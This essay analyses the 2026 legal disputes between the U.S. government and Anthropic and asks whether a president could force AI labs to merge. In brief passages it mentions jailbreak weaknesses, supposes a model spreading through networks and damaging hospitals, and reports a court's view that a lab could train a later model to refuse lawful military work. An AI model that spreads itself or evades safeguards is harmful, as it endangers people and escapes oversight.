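The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic began over the terms of a contract. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

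In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

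Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If it refused, he said, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or it might use the DPA to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

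Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

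The ban on contractors could have done the most damage. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, pointed out that Amazon and Google are both Pentagon contractors and also supply Anthropic's compute. They added that when the government wanted comparable restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei, Congress passed a law. (Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.)

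The administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat by then. It never explained why, but the designation was probably easier to defend than a disputed use of the DPA, because the government has wide freedom to choose what it buys.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3 under two laws. The first, section 3252 of title 10, dates from 2010 and covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more loosely and includes the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. When Endrias and Rozenshtein wrote, the only publicly reported use of either law was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported ties to Russia.

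Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The courts disagreed from the start. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, and the government appealed. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

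Lin issued her final ruling on August 27, mostly in Anthropic's favor. The government's whole case for the designation was a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's unrebutted evidence showed that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. Government lawyers then argued that the real danger was a "poisoned" update.

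Lin thought the security argument was a pretext. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying they were "very close here." By April the government was also discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and due process by denying the company a hearing beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott. The government could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

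The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by 2 to 1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can "manipulate" its product under the 2018 law without any bad motive. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each version, so it could design a later one to refuse work the department considered lawful. Anthropic could not reach models already installed, but in the majority's view this did not solve the problem, because the military could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber."

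The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Anthropic complained that it had received no advance notice, but the judges said any mistake was harmless because the company had made its case afterward and Hegseth had rejected it.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," and she thought those words limited its meaning to deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, a restriction that a company openly writes into a contract is neither hidden nor hostile. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*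 (2026). It fears that the law has become a way to coerce ordinary suppliers.

The two rulings interpret different statutes, and those interpretations are compatible. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252. The rulings conflict over why the government acted, and each explanation has some support. Hegseth set a deadline for accepting one contract term and acted when it passed, which fits the D.C. Circuit's explanation. Lin's explanation better fits the government's broader measures, which the D.C. Circuit did not have to rule on. A department that only wanted a more dependable supplier had no need to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and Trump's ban also covered agencies with no military role, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

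*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) gives the best practical argument for the government. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not justify a boycott.

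Anthropic also invoked the 1952 steel ruling to argue that Trump had no power from Congress or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected this claim, the only one she decided entirely for the government. Anthropic had mentioned the contracting statutes only in passing, and under a 1994 Supreme Court decision, a claim that a president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Anthropic also had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded whatever constitutional authority he had to give the order. This loss is a poor guide to how courts would treat a seizure, because a president has a much stronger claim to direct federal agencies than to take private property. Lin did cite the steel case to support blocking the officials who carried out Trump's order, since Trump was not a defendant.

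On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favorable to the executive, a fairly small sample. Meanwhile, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the department, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

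### The June export directive

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that only asked AI companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release.

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a particular company that it needs a license for some export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department regularly sends such letters about semiconductor exports to China and does not publish them. The letters usually concern specific customers, but this one covered nearly every non-American in the world. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New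 Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export control law.

Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safety controls. The company considered the weaknesses minor and said other AI models had them too.

Anthropic responded by turning off both models for all users, including Americans. It probably had little choice. The directive also covered foreigners living in the United States and companies incorporated abroad, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality before restoring access. Commerce withdrew the directive about 18 days later.

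Lawyers disagreed about whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under Commerce's rules, releasing "technology" or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Someone who types a question into Claude gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore describes the government's position as a considerable stretch. In 2016 Commerce said that having potential access to a technology is not a release unless something reveals the technology itself. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

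The government's best counterargument is distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a competing model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review replies that programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, though with difficulty, yet Commerce's rules expressly do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein also raised the possibility that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it helped someone build a controlled item. But Commerce had restricted the models as a whole and had not identified any such answers.

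The two provisions the letter cited also fit the order poorly. One was a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to every nationality. The other, a law on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security, at least covers the right subject. Commerce probably had its strongest claim over Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since access to the weights looks much more like a release of technology.

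No court is known to have ruled on any of this. Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the directive about a week later, which probably left nothing for a judge to block, as happened with the cable companies in 1919. Anthropic complied immediately, although it had good legal arguments and was already suing the government over the designation. The penalties may help explain its compliance. A willful violation of the export control law can bring up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year for disobeying a DPA priority order.

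### Buying shares

The government has also become a part owner of many companies by agreement. In August 2025 it took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, becoming its largest shareholder. Klaassen (2026) notes in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* that much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants the government had already promised Intel but not yet paid. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted federal stakes in roughly 20 companies in early June 2026 and 40 by November.

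The Defense Department made some of these deals itself. It took 15 percent of MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and in January 2026 it announced a $1 billion stake in a rocket motor business owned by L3Harris. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes* (Press 2026) concludes that these purchases are probably unlawful. The White House asked Congress to authorize them in the fiscal year 2026 defense bill, but Congress did not include the authority. The department went ahead and has never publicly stated its legal basis.

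Officials have hinted at two possible sources. One is Title III of the DPA, which lets the president "make provision" for purchases of industrial resources and for developing production capacity. Press objects that the title never mentions shares and that the president must first certify a shortage and notify Congress, which Trump had not done. Press adds that much of the lapsed Title II would have been unnecessary if Title III had already allowed the government to acquire interests in companies.

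The other possible source is a fund for strengthening the defense industry. In 2025 Congress gave it billions of dollars for "investments," which could easily include buying shares. But in December 2025 Congress listed the forms that payments from the fund may take, and the list did not include share purchases. This makes the L3Harris deal harder to defend than the earlier MP Materials deal.

A judge may never rule on these doubts, because a company that wants the government's money will not sue to block the investment. Press thinks a competitor could sue if the department awarded contracts in a way that favored a company it partly owned. The Senate has passed a bill that would give the department limited authority to buy shares, which suggests many senators see a gap in current law.

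Trump said on June 5, 2026 that the government might take stakes in AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials for months. On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill that would make such stakes compulsory. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, which would go into a public fund with voting rights and board seats.

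OpenAI then proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company, according to early July news reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. The reports describe only an offer, which they say OpenAI hoped would ease political pressure in Washington. The Techdirt article, an opinion piece, portrays the president as demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. The offer was probably legally voluntary, since OpenAI could have declined to make it without breaking any rule. But the government had shown in February and June how much trouble it could cause an AI company without taking it over.

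### The DPA as a threat

Phillips reported on September 18 that Trump claimed existing law was enough to rein in threats from AI. The claim had limited support at the time. Lin had ruled against most of the measures targeting Anthropic three weeks earlier, and Commerce had withdrawn its export directive. A week after Phillips's report, the D.C. Circuit sided with the government, but it upheld only a power to keep a product out of the military's supply chain, which would not stop a dangerous model from running elsewhere.

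The DPA came up again in November, after Jensen Huang left as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models. The scandal around his departure was dragging down stocks. According to Raw Story's *Hegseth's Pentagon floated stunning intervention to force ousted CEO's return* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post article, three people said that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders discussed using the act as leverage to make Nvidia's board bring Huang back. Nvidia announced his return on November 23.

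The DPA gives the president no clear way to choose a company's chief executive, whereas Wilson's Postmaster General had authority from Congress when he removed cable and telegraph executives. An administration official suggested that the government could instead make Nvidia devote more of its production to military projects, which might have reduced its profits. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said the law did not support this and that export controls would be more effective.

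The DPA probably made little difference to Huang's return. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations had taken place, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not seen them as a threat. Trump and Vice President JD Vance had also pushed hard for Huang's return, and it is unclear whether they knew of the idea.

### Which actions reached a judge

The only known court rulings on any of these actions concern the measures taken against Anthropic in February and March 2026. Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to sue, because it considered the two limits essential to its purpose and the measures put several billion dollars of its revenue that year at risk.

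The government usually got its way when a company cooperated. Anthropic shut off two models within hours of receiving a letter that may have exceeded Commerce's authority, and Intel and the others sold their shares by agreement. These cases show that a president can greatly influence AI companies, but they are weak evidence of what the law allows. No president has used the DPA against an AI developer to compel production or allocate resources, so no judge has had to decide how far that power reaches. The government's clearest win came when it refused, as a customer, to buy. No court has yet upheld an order dictating what an AI company builds, whom it serves or who runs it.

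## Could a president order AI labs to merge under existing law?

No current statute expressly lets a president merge AI companies, so an order would have to rest on laws Congress wrote for other purposes. People who expect or want a single national AI project have written much more about why it should exist than about its legal basis, and most assume that the labs would agree or that Congress would help.

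### Who expects a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he expected a government AI project by 2027 or 2028 because he thought no startup could handle AI systems much smarter than people. He predicted that the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). They might form a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government through defense contracts, and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's main officials. As of May 21, 2026, the labs had not merged and Congress had not provided the money, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, though some of the deadlines are still ahead.

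In AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in 2025, the White House plans to use the DPA to take data centers from companies that have fallen behind and give them to the leader, an invented company called OpenBrain. In one of the two endings, the president shuts down the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. According to the footnotes, the plan would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted, but it works in the story because they don't sue, accept token payments and get positions in the merged project.

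*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the government might proceed without the labs' consent. It could use the Defense Production Act to monopolize the compute that frontier training requires, which would in practice ban such training outside its own project without nationalizing any company. The paper says a literal reading of the act appears to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

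Other writers leave the legal question open or assume very different circumstances. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reject a national project as too dangerous. They list as an open research question how such a project would bring in other AI developers. Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that the public take over the two companies only if they fail financially, and then run them as national labs overseen by Congress. That would resemble Conrail more than the steel seizure. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued in October 2026 for public ownership without waiting for the companies to fail.

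A competing forecast, often called soft nationalization, is that the government will tighten its control over the labs without taking them over. The Cairo Review predicts that the government will begin with reporting and testing, then require permission for some training runs and releases, and later bring the labs into classified defense work. A full takeover would become a serious option only if those steps failed or a crisis struck.

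Some senators want officials to study a takeover. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill of March 2026 refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for dealing with superintelligent AI. The same words appear in Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Energy Department develop the options and send Congress a plan for federal oversight. Both proposals would make developers hand over model weights on request, and the 2025 bill would fine a company that refused at least $1 million a day. The sponsors seem to assume that officials need a new law to demand weights from every developer, and that Congress would decide about nationalization. Neither proposal is known to have become law.

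### An order with six commands

Suppose a president declares that the race among AI companies threatens national security, and signs an order placing three American labs under one federal director. Congress has not declared war or passed a new law, the DPA is still in force, and none of the labs has refused a military order. The order makes six demands, and a court would probably examine each separately, as the Supreme Court did with the two parts of the Iran hostage deal in 1981.

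| Command | Closest legal source | Jackson's category | Likely response in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer control of the companies | DPA allocation of facilities | Third | Early injunction |
| Hand over model weights | DPA inspections and priority orders | First for limited access; third for sharing with rivals | Allow some access, block sharing |
| Pool compute | DPA allocation | First if limited; probably third if total | Uphold a limited order |
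| Move staff | None | Third | Refuse to force anyone to work |
| Stop separate training | DPA allocation | First if it frees scarce compute; otherwise probably third | Hard to predict |
| Suspend antitrust law | DPA voluntary agreements | Third | Let states and private parties sue |

These are predictions, since no court has ruled on any of the six for an AI company.

### Control of the companies

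The president's lawyers would begin with the Defense Production Act's power to allocate facilities on whatever conditions national defense requires. They would argue that a lab is a facility and that requiring a common director is a condition. They would add that no law expressly forbids the order, so it belongs at least in Jackson's second category.

The labs would reply that shares, contracts and board seats are not facilities in any ordinary sense, and that the power to decide who uses a data center does not include the power to replace the managers of the company that uses it. When Congress has wanted the government to run a plant, it has said so and has usually set conditions, such as the company having refused to fill an order. It also let the DPA's own requisition power lapse in 1953. Like Truman, the president would be bypassing the procedures Congress provided, which would probably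 put the order in the third category. The tariff ruling also favors the labs, because no president since 1950 is known to have interpreted "allocate" to include a power to merge companies.

The government could argue that the labs should give up control now and sue for money later. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co. (1984), the pesticide case about trade secrets, the Supreme Court said judges should not block a taking "duly authorized by law" if the owner can seek compensation afterward. But that rule covers only takings that a law authorizes, so a judge who found no such law could block the transfer at once.

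### Model weights

The government has a stronger claim to see a model's weights than to own them, and it could try to inspect them under the DPA. If a lab already supplies a model for use on military systems, as Anthropic has, a priority order might also require the lab to deliver it. The president could plausibly claim that such a request falls in Jackson's first category.

A demand for all of a lab's models is much harder to justify under either power. Copying a model to run it goes well beyond inspecting it. Labs mostly sell access to their models rather than the weights, and they may never have supplied their strongest models to anyone. They could therefore argue that the government was demanding a product they do not sell.

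The order would be weakest where it required the three labs to share weights with one another. The DPA restricts disclosure of confidential information that officials collect under its inspection power. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority. A judge could let cleared officials examine a model at a secure site but forbid them to give it to a competitor.

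Either side could argue from security. Aschenbrenner thinks only the government can protect advanced models from Chinese spies. FAI's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a think tank's critique of Blackburn's draft, argues that government copies of the models would give thieves more places to attack. It counts 159 successful intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014, and notes that foreign hackers breached a plant that makes nuclear weapons parts in July 2025. A lab could cite that record to show that handing over its weights would cause harm that money could not repair.

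### Compute

The allocation power fits compute better than anything else in the order, because chips and data centers are materials and facilities. Its wording closely follows the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which the Supreme Court considered in L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles (1944). Officials had cut off a fuel dealer's supply of heating oil for about a year because it broke the rationing rules. The Court upheld the cutoff, reasoning that the government could direct scarce fuel away from an inefficient or wasteful distributor, but said officials could not use the allocation power simply to punish someone.

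A president could use that case to defend reserving part of each lab's compute for a specific defense project. But to control how compute is distributed across the civilian market, the president would first have to make the findings the DPA requires about scarcity and defense needs. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan to monopolize compute would almost certainly require those findings. Courts usually defer to them, but would want some evidence of a shortage.

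The plan in AI 2027 goes much further because it would close competing projects and have most of their compute sold to one company. That lasting transfer of ownership looks more like the requisition power that Congress let lapse. Under the major questions doctrine, a court would expect Congress to have authorized it more clearly.

The government might be able to take the labs' compute without their cooperation, because the labs rent much of it from cloud companies. Officials could direct a cloud company to give that capacity to the national project. The company would have little reason to resist, since the DPA protects it from damages if it breaks its contract with a lab to comply. A lab would therefore have to sue the government quickly, before its training runs stopped.

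Electricity for the chips may be easier to arrange. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* suggests using DPA priority orders to speed up the electricity supply for one enormous training run, and possibly requisitioning electricity from nearby plants. Priority orders for turbines and transformers would be fairly routine. The requisition power no longer exists, so officials would have to justify taking the electricity as an allocation.

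### Staff

The government could offer researchers jobs at the merged lab, but it could not make them accept. The DPA excludes employment contracts from its compulsory orders, and the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In United States v. Kozminski (1988), the Supreme Court defined involuntary servitude to include work forced through the law or the threat of legal action. Making a researcher stay by threatening prosecution would clearly meet that definition.

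The military draft, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1918, is an exception to the ban on forced labor. But the government's authority to draft people expired in 1973, so Congress would have to restore it. Even then, drafting engineers to work at a nominally private company would raise a harder legal question than drafting soldiers.

A merger order could transfer a lab's employees to the new company, but they could then quit. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on experience on the technical side of a frontier lab to argue that much of a lab's success depends on a few researchers and on unwritten working habits. Many of these researchers are already rich, and California does not enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. jhallard imagines a government that compels one lab step by step and ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the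 frontier. The scenario is speculative and deliberately leaves out the law, but the risk of losing researchers is a real weakness of a merger order.

### Separate training and free speech

To stop the three labs from training models outside the merged project, the president could again rely on allocation. The Commerce Department's rules already allow directives that make a company stop or reduce production. In October 1942, the War Production Board shut down most American gold mines, hoping to free miners and equipment for metals more important to the war. The owners later sued for compensation. In United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co. (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government had not taken the mines, because it had never occupied or used them.

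That case could help a president because it is an example of officials shutting down an industry to free scarce resources, and because it suggests that labs might receive nothing for training runs they had to cancel. But the gold order was meant to move resources to more important work. An order banning training because the models were dangerous would have a different purpose, and the DPA was not written to regulate dangerous products. If a president presented a safety measure as a response to a chip shortage, courts could reject the invented reason, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when the Commerce Department tried to add a citizenship question to the census.

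Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that agencies need new legislation even to create a system for approving advanced models. That conclusion applies at least as strongly to a ban on labs training models separately.

The labs would also raise the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. Their main example is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish his encryption program without a government license. A district court treated the code as speech in 1996, and an appeals panel later agreed about source code that programmers read. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion, so the case left no binding rule. Weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code because people cannot learn what the developer meant by reading billions of numbers.

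A lab's choices about how its model should behave are a stronger candidate for First Amendment protection. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) argues that a model's trained values are arguably expressive choices, and that forcing a company to change them also raises questions under the steel ruling. A limit on how much compute a lab may use would therefore be easier to defend than an order dictating its models' values. If the federal director also stopped researchers from publishing their work, the government would need to show an immediate and extremely serious danger.

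The free-speech claims are unlikely to defeat the whole order. They would be strongest against the parts that gave the director control over model outputs or what researchers publish.

### Antitrust law

The president cannot suspend a statute just because it is inconvenient. Federal antitrust law bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and combining three of the leading labs could easily do that. The closest exceptions are the DPA's protections for voluntary agreements and for companies that follow compulsory orders.

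Neither exception fits well, because a forced merger is not voluntary and protection from damages would not stop a judge from ordering the companies to separate. The Justice Department could decline to sue, but states, competitors and customers can bring their own cases. In California v. American Stores Co. (1990), the Supreme Court held that a state could ask a court to break up a supermarket merger that federal regulators had already approved.

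An official's encouragement would not protect the labs either. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co. (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known about and supported their plan to prop up gasoline prices. The Court replied that Congress had set out a procedure for getting immunity, and the companies had not followed it.

Under a voluntary agreement, unlike a merger, the labs would remain separate companies with their own owners, staff and models. They could agree to share warnings about dangerous capabilities, follow the same security rules, or run a joint safety project, but the government could not force a lab to join. An agreement might reduce the pressure to race, but it could not give one director control of all frontier AI development.

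### Who would pay

Even a president with the power to take over the labs would need money from Congress. Under the Constitution, "No Money shall be drawn from the Treasury" without an appropriation. The Antideficiency Act also forbids officials to spend or promise money that Congress has not provided. At its March 2026 valuation, OpenAI alone was worth about 28 times the Defense Department's fiscal year 2027 request for its Defense Production Act programs.

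A president could start a takeover before Congress had voted any money for it. The order could direct the labs to keep their revenue and pay their own expenses, as in most past seizures. If the labs later won compensation in court, the money could come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for paying judgments against the government.

That would be a weak basis for a lasting project. The Judgment Fund pays court judgments and settlements, not the cost of new data centers. Investors and lenders could refuse to put more money into a lab whose ownership was in dispute, and Congress could forbid spending on the director's office. If the labs could not raise enough private money for the next generation of models, the president would have to ask Congress for funding, and Congress could attach conditions.

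### If the facts were different

A declaration of war would help the president with some of the six commands. It would clearly trigger the old factory law in title 10, which covers products that a company could make but does not yet sell. It would also make judges more willing to accept military findings about scarce compute. But the president could still use the factory law only after a company refused an order, and no wartime law covers AI labs the way the 1916 act covered railroads. The president would also have less reason to act alone, because a Congress that had just declared war could quickly pass whatever else was needed. In 1941, Congress passed the First War Powers Act eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

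The president would have a stronger case if a lab refused to fill a valid compulsory military order for a model under 50 U.S.C. 3816. If a court accepted that a model counts as an "article," the statute would let the president seize that lab's facilities. The seizure would then fall in Jackson's first category, and a judge would probably allow it.

The government could take over all three labs this way only if it gave each one a valid order and each one refused. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 would not count, because it rejected a contract term, not a compulsory order under this law. If the government did take over all three, it could perhaps appoint the same person to run them, since in 1918 it had one company operate another's seized gun works. That would still not be a merger. The law allows the government to run the facilities for military production, but does not mention combining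 companies or giving one owner's secrets to another.

An AI disaster is the hardest case because the president might have to act within hours. If a model from one of the labs were spreading through computer networks and damaging hospitals, a president who ordered officials to disconnect the data centers running it would have a good chance in court. Several justices in the 1952 steel case left room for presidential action in a true emergency, and the law has long allowed officials to destroy property to stop an immediate danger. In United States v. Caltex (1952), decided six months after the steel case, the Supreme Court held that the Army did not have to pay for oil facilities it had blown up in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese.

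The case for an emergency merger is much weaker. Disconnecting a model stops the danger, while combining three companies takes months, which gives Congress time to meet and vote. The president would also have to explain why a failure at one lab justified taking over the other two. Declaring a national emergency would not by itself authorize a merger, because the National Emergencies Act only activates powers found in other laws. The president might get further with an order that paused all three labs for a week or two and expired unless Congress extended it, a possibility that Frankfurter left open in 1952.

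### Labs that agree under threat

If the three labs agreed to merge, the president would not need the power to force them. Their boards would approve a deal, shareholders would normally vote on it, and federal antitrust officials could choose not to object. The president would have to make refusing look worse than accepting. AI 2027 and Aschenbrenner both rely on something like this, and it is probably the easiest way to get a merger without a new law.

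In 2026, the government showed that it has many ways to apply pressure. Threatening to do something lawful usually does not invalidate the resulting agreement. If the Pentagon may lawfully stop buying a model, it may generally say that it will. But a threat to punish a company for its opinions is different. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court let the gun group sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its views. A lab could make a similar claim if officials threatened it for criticizing the government.

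But a lab that had accepted the deal might not want to sue. Its executives might have seats on the merged project's board, and suing could bring back the original threat. Shareholders could claim that the directors had sold the company too cheaply, and states could challenge the merger under antitrust law. Those lawsuits would be more about the deal than about the president's power, so the government might get the merged lab it wanted without any court deciding whether the president could have ordered the merger.

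One company's consent would not bind the others. Sam Altman was floating the idea that all leading AI companies give the government a 5 percent stake, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). A month earlier, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) had described Anthropic as not taking part in a similar plan. A lab that would not give up a small stake would probably be even less willing to give up its independence, and a merger without that lab would leave much of the race in place.

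### Would a court act in time?

People who expect a merger anyway have two main replies to the legal objections. One is that judges will not stop a president in a real emergency. In Korematsu v. United States (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, a decision it has since condemned. But Congress had backed that exclusion with a criminal law, and the Court still required legal authority for wartime detention. In Ex parte Endo, decided the same day, it held that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it admitted was loyal, because nothing had authorized it to do so.

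In a more recent example, the Supreme Court blocked a federal ban on evictions in August 2021, although the Delta variant of COVID-19 was spreading quickly. It cited the steel ruling for the point that officials may not act unlawfully even for a good purpose. But the ban had been in force for most of the previous year, and in June the Court had refused to lift it.

An emergency can also make a judge less willing to block an order that is probably illegal. Before granting a preliminary injunction, a judge considers the public interest as well as the legal arguments. In Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training mainly because it gave great weight to senior officers' judgment. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in April 2026 when it refused, during a war, to suspend Anthropic's designation. Such deference is a serious problem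 for the labs, especially in disputes over compute. It would help the president less in defending permanent control of the companies, which is hard to present as an urgent military need.

The other reply is that a court may rule too late. The weights of a frontier model can fit on a thumb drive, as FAI notes, so officials could copy them long before a judge heard full arguments. A court could order the government to delete its copies, but it could not be certain that none were left, and a rival's engineers would still know what they had learned.

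The harm a copy does depends on who gets it. If it stays on a secure government computer, the lab can keep using and selling its model. The copy also loses value quickly. In jhallard's scenario, a model the government obtains falls behind the frontier within a quarter. Giving the weights and training methods to a competitor does more damage, because the competitor can use them to build its next model. A leak to the public would be worse still, since nobody could recall the copies.

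These risks give a judge a good reason to act early, and a lab could ask for a temporary order on the first day. In 2026 a court blocked the first measure against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, which would be too slow to stop someone from copying a file, but a temporary order can come within hours. The labs also have an advantage over the steel companies, whose mills Sawyer could legally possess by telegram, because officials who want usable weights need passwords, encryption keys and help from engineers. A lab could refuse to provide these until a judge ruled, though its executives would risk prosecution if the president's order turned out to be valid. If a cloud company held the data, the lab would need a judge to restrain the officials before that company complied.

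An early court win for the labs might not last, because a higher court can suspend an injunction while the government appeals, as happened the day after Judge Pine's ruling in 1952. In McMahon v. New York (2025), the Supreme Court let the administration dismiss nearly 1,400 Education Department employees while the lawsuit over their jobs continued. If the justices also let a merger proceed during a lawsuit, the labs could win the case after their staff had scattered and their competitors had studied their models.

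A judge could reduce that risk with a narrower order, much as the Supreme Court froze steelworkers' wages in May 1952. The judge could let officials enter the buildings and inspect the models, but forbid them to copy weights, share secrets or combine research teams until the courts decided whether the president had that power. The government would find such an order harder to attack on appeal, because officials could still watch for an immediate danger.
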